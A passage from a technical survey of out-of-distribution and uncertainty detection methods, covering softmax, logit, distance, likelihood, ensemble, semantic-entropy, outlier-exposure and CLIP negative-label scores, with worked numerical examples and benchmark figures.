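On ImageNet, the later output scores beat softmax by about four percentage points on far-OOD images but hardly at all on near-OOD ones. ODIN was designed to replace the softmax baseline but did worse than it on three of the four tests. Of the five scores, ASH did best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10.

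A more recent comparison, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each trained differently. Methods that reshape the representation took several of the top places, and the maximum softmax probability was among the lower-ranked methods. Yet it separated the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for a score based on distance to the nearest training examples and 0.50 for GRAM, a score based on statistics of the network's internal activity. This made it worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Its AUROC for separating them from familiar images was 0.91 when the classifier had labelled the familiar images correctly, but only 0.68 when the classifier had labelled them incorrectly.

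Output scores were the most consistent category across network designs in the benchmarks of *CORE* (2026). Changes in training can still make them less reliable. Krumpl and colleagues found that aggressive methods such as CutMix narrow the range of maximum logits, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

Researchers are still finding new ways to use logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduced LogitGap, a score based on the gap between the top logit and the rest. It had the best average result in the paper's ImageNet test, where maximum logit, energy and ODIN all scored about 0.84, within a percentage point of one another. LogitGap would give inputs A and B the same score because it ignores the overall level of the logits, which is evidently not always a handicap.

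### Rising confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of neural network classifiers becomes more certain as an input moves away from anything in their training.

A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. When an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the largest logit and the rest keeps widening, and softmax pushes the top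 probability toward 1. For two classes whose logits differ by α, the top probability is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10.

Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this. Energy and maximum logit fail too whenever the leading logit itself keeps rising.

The theorem covers only piecewise linear networks, which include many convolutional networks but not transformers, because attention layers are not piecewise linear. Pixel values also have a minimum and a maximum, so there is a limit to how far an image can be from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not apply directly to images, though they still constructed noise images that received high confidence.

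Approximate Bayesian methods offer a partial repair. Ordinary training produces one set of weights. A Bayesian method keeps a distribution over plausible weights and averages the predictions. For two classes, if m is the average logit and v its variance across those weights, the confidence is approximately σ(|z|), with

z = m / √(1 + πv/8),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Far from the data, m grows in proportion to α and v in proportion to α². The top and bottom of the fraction then grow at the same rate, and z levels off. In the example above, with m = α and v = α², confidence is 0.70 at α = 1 and never exceeds about 0.83.

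Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, for two-class networks, a distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to limit confidence far from the training data. Engineers can add this distribution after training, without changing the predicted labels, by using a Laplace approximation, which estimates the spread of plausible weights from the curvature of the loss.

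However, a ceiling below 1 can still be very high. If v were a hundredth as large in the example, the ceiling would be 0.9999999. The same three researchers addressed this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) by adding variance that grows with the cube of the distance, which brings confidence down to an even split between the classes. Both results concern inputs very far away, so they offer no guarantee for a new kind of animal that looks much like a familiar one, which is the harder case for most gates. A Language Log writer mentioned the first paper as one response to speech systems that transcribe French as English, but thought it unclear how far such ideas could go.

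### Ensembles

An ensemble is a more direct way to sample plausible models. Engineers train several networks, usually with different random starting weights, and measure how much their predictions differ:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions.

Suppose two members choose between "smoke" and "cloud". If both give each label a probability of 0.5, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each member's, so the disagreement is zero. Their shared uncertainty suggests that the image is ambiguous. If one gives "smoke" 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's has only 0.47 bits, which leaves a disagreement of 0.53 bits. This disagreement is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and it suggests that the training data did not determine which label is correct.

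If both ensemble members give "smoke" a probability of 0.95 for an image of steam, their disagreement is again zero, but both are wrong. This is likely when the members share the same training data, architecture and objective. If the training images include many white plumes labelled "smoke" and no steam, the members will tend to make the same mistake. Different random starting weights don't prevent this, because they only change predictions that the training data don't settle.

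Treating the members as independent can therefore make their agreement look far more reassuring than it is. If five networks each make a certain error on 10% of inputs, all five make it together on 1 input in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but on 1 in 10 if they fail on the same inputs. Members with different training data or designs should share fewer errors. The other drawback is computation, since five networks take about five times as much as one to train and to run.

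### Scores for language models

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary for each token. The number of possible answers is enormous, and many mean the same thing. Three kinds of score are common.

| Score | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | Token probabilities, which some providers withhold | Almost none |
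| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens, or a second request |
| Agreement across answers | Text only, in the simplest version | Several more answers, and a comparison of their meanings |

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it:

log p(answer | question) = Σ_t log p(token_t | question, earlier tokens).

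Every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, so long answers look less certain, and engineers often divide by the length. A deeper problem is that the score measures confidence in a particular wording. A model may be sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra while dividing its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". When a model reasons at length before answering, the final tokens may mostly copy its conclusion, so they have a probability near 1 even if another attempt would have reached a different conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before it was trained to be an assistant, and much less so afterwards.

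Stated confidence means asking the model how likely its answer is to be right. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that, for assistants of that period, stated figures were usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often cutting the calibration error by about half. But the figure is itself generated text, and it need not match the probabilities behind the answer. Models also tend to favour a few round numbers. If most answers come with "90%" or "95%", a gate has few useful thresholds.

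Agreement across answers avoids both the wording problem and the reliance on a self-report. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks how often the answers agree. In semantic entropy, the best-known version, a second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. With p(c) as the share of answers in group c, the score is

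semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c).

Suppose ten attempts at the Australia question give "Canberra" four times and the two longer versions three times each. Entropy over the exact texts is 1.57 bits, but semantic entropy is zero because all ten answers have the same meaning. If the model instead answers "Canberra" five times and "Sydney" five times, both measures give 1 bit. Entropy over exact texts would therefore rate the model as less certain when its answers agree than when they are split between two cities.

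Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Across 30 combinations of task and model, it detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. They used open models from 2023, such as Llama 2, so the figures may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

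Repeated answers come from a single set of weights, so they have even more in common than answers from the members of an ensemble. Like CircleClar, semantic entropy therefore misses any error the model repeats every time. The score can also be wrong in the other direction. If a question has two valid readings and the model answers each correctly, the answers fall into two groups and the score rises, although the model has made no factual mistake.

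## Scores read from internal representations and input likelihood

Output scores cannot reflect information that a network discards before the logits. A small CIFAR-10 classifier may reduce a representation of 512 numbers to ten logits, so two images with identical logits can have very different representations. Distance scores measure how far an input's representation lies from those of familiar inputs. Likelihood scores estimate how probable the input itself is, usually with a separate model.

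### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard distance score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. An engineer can add it to any trained classifier:

1. Run the training images through the classifier and store each one's representation, usually from the layer just before the logits.
2. Average the representations within each class c to get a class mean μ_c.
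3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. It records how much each feature varies around the class means and which features vary together.
4. For a new input with representation h, compute

s(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The expression after "min" is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input to a class mean. With a single feature, the unsquared distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

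Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), and its two features are uncorrelated with variances of 9 and 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 away from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are √(3²/9) = 1 and √(3²/1) = 3, because a deviation of 3 is common in the first feature and rare in the second. If both features instead have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9, they usually rise and fall together, so (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0 and (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5.

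Lee and colleagues justify the method with a known result. If the representations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and all classes share one covariance, then the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax layer's output. But a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian representations, and Lee and colleagues say only that it might. Their best evidence was that labelling images by the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

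For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers, the distance score accepted 45% of the unfamiliar images at the 95% setting, compared with 68% for the top softmax probability and 13% for ODIN. When Lee and colleagues added a small change to each image, similar to the one ODIN uses, the distance score accepted 8%.

Class labels may not matter much to the Mahalanobis score. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version without class information detected unfamiliar images almost as well. This suggests that the score mostly measures familiarity and has little to do with whether the classifier chose the right class. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) tested how well the score separates correct from incorrect classifications. Its AUROC was 0.46 for one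 CIFAR-100 classifier and 0.72 for another, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the top softmax probability.

### Corrections for shared features and for length

The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction in the representation, including those that don't help tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar. The two datasets separated along the 120 directions with the most variance but looked the same along the rest.

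Those remaining directions add noise. If 500 of them each contribute about 1 to the squared distance, their total is about 500 but typically varies by about 32 from one input to the next. An unfamiliar image that adds 30 in the informative directions is then hard to notice. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the shared part:

relative distance = d²(h, μ_c) − d²(h, μ_0).

Here d² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the last term uses a single mean and covariance fitted to all the training data, ignoring class. Uninformative directions add nearly the same amount to both terms, so their contributions largely cancel.

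This raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR test and from 0.53 to 0.69 on DNA sequences. The plain softmax probability scored 0.80 and 0.67 on the same tests, so most of the gain only brought the distance score up to the level of that baseline. The gain also depended on the model. On CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant that includes some outside its supported topics, the correction raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92 for a language model that Ren and colleagues had not fine-tuned. After they fine-tuned the model, AUROC was about 0.98 with or without the correction. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features.

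Mahalanobis distance can also mislead when representations vary widely in length, meaning their Euclidean distance from zero. In a Gaussian with many dimensions, nearly all samples from one class should have about the same length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that lengths vary far more than this in many ImageNet classifiers. In those models, an image with a short representation tends to get a small Mahalanobis distance whatever it shows. Black and other single-colour images often have short representations, so a gate can accept them as familiar.

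Their correction divides every representation by its length before fitting the means and covariance. They tested it on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, counting a kind as a failure if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. For one classifier, failures fell from 14 to zero.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) avoid the Gaussian assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. A statistical test had shown that their classifier's representations were not Gaussian within each class. Their method scales all representations to length 1 and uses the distance from the new input to its kth nearest stored training example as the score. They chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

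With k = 1, a single mislabelled or odd training image could make an unfamiliar input look familiar. But if k is large, such as 50, a legitimate class with fewer than 50 stored examples would look unfamiliar. The method also has to keep the training representations available for search, though modern software can search even very large collections in milliseconds.

On five sets of unfamiliar images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted an average of 29% as familiar, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers, accepting 9% against 28%, but much worse on the Places365 scene photographs, accepting 84% against 48%.

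### ViM

ViM (virtual-logit matching; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines the representation with the logits. It uses the observation that training representations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The part of a new representation outside those directions is its residual, r. A long residual suggests an unfamiliar input, but on its own it doesn't measure how well the input matches any particular class.

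ViM therefore turns the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class. It multiplies the residual's length by a constant α, chosen so that the result is on average as large as the top logit on training images. The score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

ViM(x) = exp(α‖r‖) / (exp(α‖r‖) + Σ_k exp(z_k)).

A high ViM score suggests that an input is unfamiliar. If two inputs both have logits of (10, 6, 6), any score computed only from the outputs is the same for both. But if their scaled residuals, α‖r‖, are 2 and 12, their ViM scores are 0.0003 and 0.88. ViM ranks inputs in the same order as α‖r‖ minus the energy score, so it amounts to the energy score with a penalty for the residual. On four sets of unfamiliar images, ViM reached an average AUROC of 0.91 with one ImageNet classifier, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier method tested.

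Müller and Hein compared these scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images.

| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, representations scaled to length 1 | 34.9% |

Nearest neighbours did worse than Mahalanobis distance here, but Sun and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. The choice of classifier often affects the results more than the choice of score. Plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 20% of unfamiliar images with the best of the 44 models and 96% with the worst. Scaling the representations to length 1 cut the worst figure to 45%, but it made results slightly worse for three models, two of which already had well-behaved lengths. An operator who picks a score from published averages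 still needs to test it on the model in use.

### Several layers

Early layers of an image classifier encode textures and edges, which the last layers may discard. Lee and colleagues therefore computed a Mahalanobis score at every layer and took a weighted sum. For out-of-distribution images of house numbers, this cut the share accepted as in-distribution from 45% to 9%.

The weights are a weak point because engineers usually fit them by training a small classifier to separate familiar examples from unfamiliar ones, so they have to guess what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Capelli and colleagues tested what happens when the guess is wrong. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, weights fitted on scene photographs detected other scene photographs with an AUROC of 0.99. Weights fitted on house numbers gave 0.03 on the same photographs, which means the score almost always ranked a scene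 photograph as more familiar than a CIFAR-100 image. The last layer alone scored 0.97. An older convolutional network scored 0.99 on this test with either set of weights.

Capelli and colleagues propose MACS, a method that needs no unfamiliar examples. It compresses the data at each layer into a short vector, groups similar vectors from the training images into clusters, and counts which classes occur in each cluster. MACS uses these counts to compute class probabilities at each layer for a new image, then compares them with the usual pattern for the class the network predicts. If a fire camera's network labels an image "smoke" but its middle layers show the pattern typical of "cloud", the score falls.

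With the vision transformer, MACS detected scene photographs with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the top softmax probability. The two tied on house numbers, and softmax was better at finding ordinary errors. The advantage of MACS was clearest on images that an attacker had altered to produce confident mistakes, and on one such attack it scored 0.87 to softmax's 0.55. Computing the score took nearly as long as running the transformer, and almost three times as long as running the older network.

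### Keeping the tokens apart

A language model produces a representation for every token, but a distance score needs a single vector, so the usual solution is to average the representations. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can hide an anomaly. Suppose every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two kinds of text.

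AP-OOD replaces the plain average with weighted ones. It learns a set of vectors w, and for each w it gives token h_t a weight proportional to exp(β w·h_t), where β controls how uneven the weights are. It then compares each weighted average with the same weighted average over the whole reference collection. In the example, with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar text's token at (1, 1) gets 98% of the weight, and the weighted average of w·h_t is 1.93. For the unfamiliar text, w·h_t is zero for both tokens, so the average is zero. With β = 0, all tokens have equal weight, and the method can reduce to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

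Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. At the 95% setting, AP-OOD accepted an average of 5% of inputs across four kinds of unfamiliar text, compared with 28% for the best competing method and 40% for Mahalanobis distance between averages. The older scores did worst on news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where Mahalanobis distance accepted 92% of articles and AP-OOD accepted 13%.

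Results were much weaker for a model that translates English into French. AP-OOD still accepted 75% of unfamiliar sentences when it used input representations and 70% when it used output representations. These were the lowest rates in the comparison, but they are too high for AP-OOD to offer much protection.

### Likelihood and perplexity

Generative models seem to offer a more direct test. They learn the distribution of their training data and can assign a probability or density p(x) to a new input. Many score the input one pixel or token at a time and add up the log-probabilities, as a language model does for an answer. A gate can then divert low-likelihood inputs.

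For text, the usual form is perplexity, which corrects for length:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ_t log p(token_t | earlier tokens)),

where L is the number of tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Engineers can compute perplexity for a prompt, or for the model's own answer given the prompt. Some also add perplexity or Mahalanobis distance to guard models as an extra signal.

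Hofmann and colleagues measured the perplexity of the answers. For the summariser, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.64 for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and it scored 0.42 on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, which is worse than guessing. For the translator, it reached 0.72, about the same as Mahalanobis distance. They attribute the difference to the fact that an article has many good summaries while a sentence has few good translations, so a summariser spreads its probability widely even on familiar articles. Fluent but useless answers may add to the problem, because a stock sentence can be highly probable to the model and so have a low perplexity. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a summariser trained on BBC news often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

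### When unfamiliar images get higher likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues described a more basic problem in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). Image models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. The problem also appears in diffusion models, a later kind of image generator. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) report an AUROC of 0.09 for likelihood on this pair of datasets in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. This means that a random picture of a house number had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about nine times out of ten.

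Reversing the score doesn't solve the problem, because likelihood sometimes ranks images correctly. When the familiar images were celebrity faces and the unfamiliar ones came from CIFAR-10, the familiar images usually had higher likelihood, giving an AUROC of 0.81. Reversing the score would lower that to 0.19.

One explanation for high likelihoods on unfamiliar images is that the images are simple. A house number is often a plain digit on a smooth wall, so each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. A model can give such an image a high likelihood without having seen anything like it, because it has learned from other pictures how to continue a smooth patch. Engineers can partly correct for this by comparing the likelihood with the image's size after ordinary compression.

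A related explanation is that the log-likelihood sums a term for every pixel, and background pixels can outnumber those of the object. A likelihood ratio is meant to cancel the background's contribution by subtracting the log-likelihood under a second model that captures only background patterns. Ren and colleagues describe their relative Mahalanobis distance as applying the same idea to representations.

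Suppose a familiar photograph has a log-likelihood of −3,000 under the full model and −3,200 under the background model, while an image of a house number has −2,000 and −2,050. The house number has the higher likelihood under the full model, but subtracting the background values gives the photograph the higher log-likelihood ratio, 200 compared with 50. This correction works only if the background model captures what makes the house number easy to predict.

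### Typicality

High density can also be a poor sign of familiarity in principle. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and the density is highest at the origin. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so the distance is usually close to √1000, or about 31.6. Nearly every sample lies between 29 and 34. The density at the origin is e^500 times higher than at a distance of 31.6, but the region near the origin has so little volume that samples practically never fall there.

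The thin shell where samples do fall is called the typical set. A typicality test therefore treats a likelihood that is too high as a warning as well:

atypicality = |log p(x) − average log p for familiar inputs|.

In the Gaussian example, the log density of a sample usually differs from the average by about 22. At the origin it differs by 500, so the test would flag the origin, although a likelihood gate would give it the best possible score. Plain Mahalanobis distance would also fail to flag the origin, because it is smallest at the mean.

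Barkley and colleagues collected the AUROCs below, which use CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The methods did not all use the same generative model, so small differences mean little.

| Score | House numbers | Celebrity faces | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Typicality test | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The likelihood ratio didn't fix the failure on house numbers. The typicality test did, but it was barely better than guessing on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like CIFAR-10's. The test requires only that an input's likelihood match the average, which is a weak requirement. In the Gaussian example, a point with one coordinate at 31.6 and the rest at zero passes, even though a coordinate that extreme is practically impossible.

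Other repairs use the shape of the distribution around the input. Lu and colleagues describe one that estimates how many independent directions the model's images can vary in near that point, to tell whether the high density there covers a meaningful amount of probability. Such measures don't always improve much on density. *Geometry over Density* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.850 for geometry-based scores and 0.839 for density-based scores on one diffusion model.

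A better representation can make a much larger difference. Barkley and colleagues use a ratio that compares how steeply the log density changes at a point with how sharply it curves. For the Gaussian above, the ratio is 0 at the origin and about 1 for typical samples. Its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was 0.48 when a diffusion model computed it on the images themselves, and 0.97 when a small diffusion model computed it on representations from DINOv3, a large image model that Meta trained without labels. Plain Mahalanobis distance with a single mean also scored 0.97 on those representations.

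Barkley and colleagues found that the choice between the two scores mattered less as the model grew. On a harder test with ImageNet photographs, the gap between their AUROCs was 0.093 with the smallest DINOv3 model and 0.005 with the largest, where both scored about 0.88. The trend was similar for text. On the CLINC requests, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.79 with BERT, a language model from 2018, to 0.90 with a version of Qwen3 from 2025, even though it averaged the tokens.

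## Detectors that use examples or knowledge of unfamiliar inputs

Most of the scores above need only a trained model and its familiar data. Designers of a gate can often also collect examples of inputs that the system should divert, or use a second model that has already learned the names of many things outside the system's task.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on its usual labelled images together with a separate collection of unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the name. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) writes the loss with two terms:

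L = E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + λ · E_out[CE(f(x′), U)].

CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, which is lower when the network's predicted probabilities are closer to the target. In the first term, x is a familiar image and y is its label. In the second, x′ is an outlier and the target U gives every class the same probability. The number λ sets how much the outliers count.

With three classes, if the network gives an outlier probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss is 2.03. If it gives each class a probability of one third, the loss is 1.10, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the network toward even probabilities on outliers, while the first term keeps it confident on familiar images. The gate can then use the top softmax probability as before.

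Hendrycks and colleagues found that training with outliers significantly improved detection in image and text tasks, including for kinds of anomaly not in the training outliers. They also used outliers to reduce the tendency of generative models to give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs.

The choice of outliers matters a great deal, according to *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural photographs don't help much in finding manufacturing defects, and that outlier exposure doesn't solve cases where the normal data are highly diverse or the anomalies very subtle. For the fire camera, photographs of furniture would probably teach the network little about steam. Photographs of steam would help, but the designers would have to anticipate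 that the camera might see steam.

### A "none of these" class

The same outliers can instead get their own label. The network then has K + 1 outputs, and it learns to put probability on the extra one when an image resembles the outliers. The softmax probabilities of the known classes no longer have to add up to 1. Another option is a yes/no classifier that only separates familiar images from outliers.

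*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that these methods are closely related. They combine estimates of two quantities: p(i|x), the probability that input x is familiar, and p(k|x, i), the probability of class k if it is. For an ideal network with λ = 1 and equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, the probability of a known class k is

- with outlier exposure: p(i|x) · p(k|x, i) + (1 − p(i|x)) / K
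- with an extra class: p(i|x) · p(k|x, i), which leaves 1 − p(i|x) for "none of these".

Suppose the fire camera classifies images as smoke, cloud or clear sky. Image A is certainly familiar, but smoke and cloud are equally likely. Image B has a 0.5 chance of being familiar. If it is familiar, it has a 0.8 chance of being smoke, a 0.1 chance of being cloud and a 0.1 chance of being clear sky.

| Score | Image A | Image B |
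|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, top probability | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Extra class, top probability among known classes | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Extra class, 1 minus "none of these" | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The middle row gives the chance that the image is familiar and its label is right, which the ALICE score estimates when the label must be exact. Outlier exposure ranks B above A, although B's label is less likely to be right. The last row measures only familiarity, so a gate that used it would accept A with a perfect score even though its label has only a 50% chance of being right. The choice of output therefore matters as well as the training method. A real network also learns "none of these" only from the outliers it is trained on, so it may still assign a different kind of unfamiliar input to a known class.

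*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that the yes/no classifier was also a powerful detector, provided it was trained together with the ordinary classifier and shared its layers.

### Synthetic outliers

Engineers who lack suitable outliers can make them from familiar images. Li and colleagues describe several ways:

- crop small parts of familiar images at random
- mix the features of familiar examples
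- apply random perturbations
- treat the background of a familiar image as an outlier
- produce new images with an image generator.

The training then works much as it does with collected outliers. For example, a method called LoCoOp trains the model to spread its probability over all the classes for image regions that are unrelated to the image's class.

The aim is often to produce outliers close to the familiar data, as in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Distant outliers are easy to reject, so training on them does little to help the model detect near-OOD inputs. But an outlier that is too close may actually be a familiar input with the wrong label. For example, a crop of a dog photograph intended as an outlier may show only grass, but it may also show most of the dog. Image generators also add computation and complexity, and synthetic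 outliers may not resemble real unfamiliar inputs. A mixture of smoke and cloud images, for instance, may not look like steam.

### Other training objectives

Engineers can also change the loss on familiar images without using any outliers. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared ordinary cross-entropy with three alternatives. Prototype loss pulls each image's representation toward a learned centre for its class. Triplet loss trains the network to place an image closer to another image from its class than to an image from a different class, by at least a set margin. Average precision loss trains the network to rank a class's members above everything else.

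The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC, averaged over five training runs. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.882 / 0.910 | 0.809 / 0.805 | 0.835 / 0.912 |
| Prototype | 0.879 / 0.913 | 0.800 / 0.799 | 0.808 / 0.897 |
| Triplet | 0.889 / 0.923 | 0.770 / 0.805 | 0.744 / 0.847 |
| Average precision | 0.888 / 0.923 | 0.793 / 0.777 | 0.825 / 0.905 |

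Cross-entropy was the most reliable default. Triplet loss and average precision loss did slightly better on CIFAR-10, but neither kept that advantage with more classes. On ImageNet-200, classification accuracy was also lower with triplet loss, at 68%, than with cross-entropy, at 87%.

Genç and colleagues compared the objectives on only one small network, ResNet-18, and did not measure FPR95. They also paired each objective with a score that suited it, such as nearest-neighbour distance for triplet loss, so the results don't isolate the effect of the loss. Still, the results give engineers little reason to replace cross-entropy if the only goal is better detection.

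### Comparing an image with names

CLIP lets people describe unfamiliar inputs in words, without collecting images of them. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. To classify a photograph, the system embeds the photograph as a vector h and embeds a phrase for each known class k, such as "a photo of a dog", as a vector e_k. It then picks the class with the highest cosine similarity, cos(h, e_k).

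*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes MCM as the pioneering detector of this kind. MCM uses only the names of the known classes. It applies a softmax to the similarities and takes the largest probability as its score. Like the softmax baseline, it has the weakness that its score depends only on how the known classes compare with one another.

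Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, added names of things outside the task. Their method, NegLabel, starts with tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database. It measures how far each word's embedding lies from those of the known classes and keeps the 10,000 most distant words as negative labels. The score is the known classes' share of the total:

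S(x) = Σ_known exp(cos(h, e_k)/τ) / [Σ_known exp(cos(h, e_k)/τ) + Σ_negative exp(cos(h, e_j)/τ)].

Similarities in CLIP differ only slightly, and the temperature τ magnifies the differences. Jiang and colleagues give typical similarities of about 0.3 for an image and a matching text and 0.1 for a mismatched pair.

Suppose the known classes are "cat" and "dog", the negative labels are "bicycle" and "teapot", and τ is 0.01. The similarities below are invented.

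| Photograph | cat | dog | bicycle | teapot | Score, known names only | Score with negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Bicycle | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.982 | 0.000002 |
| Fox | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.881 | 1.000 |

With only the known names, the cat and the bicycle get the same score, because the similarity to "cat" is 0.04 higher than the similarity to "dog" in both cases. The negative labels separate the two almost perfectly, but they make the fox harder to detect, because it resembles a dog far more than it does a bicycle or a teapot. If the list also contained "fox", with a similarity of 0.31, the fox's score would fall to 0.008. But NegLabel tends to select words that are far from the known classes, so it may leave out "fox", which is close to "dog".

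The score also sums over all the known classes, so confusion between two similar dog breeds doesn't make a familiar photograph look unfamiliar. For the same reason, the gate can't use the score to detect that the system may have picked the wrong breed.

Negative labels can also cause the opposite error, in which the gate diverts an input from a known class. *NegRefine* (2025) points out that the list of negative labels may include a subcategory of a known class. CLIP tends to give specific names higher similarity than general ones, so if "bread" is a known class and "sourdough" is a negative label, the gate may divert a photograph of a loaf. WordNet's many names of people, places and organisations also take up space on the list.

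### Updating the names during use

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, presented at the AAAI conference a method called CoEvo that changes the list as images arrive. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Compute a provisional score from the text labels and from stored embeddings of earlier images.
2. If the score is close to the threshold, leave the labels and the stored images unchanged.
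3. If the image looks clearly unfamiliar, add the five nearest words in the vocabulary to the negative labels. If it looks clearly familiar, add the five most distant words.
4. Store the image's embedding with the matching known or negative label, then compute the final score.

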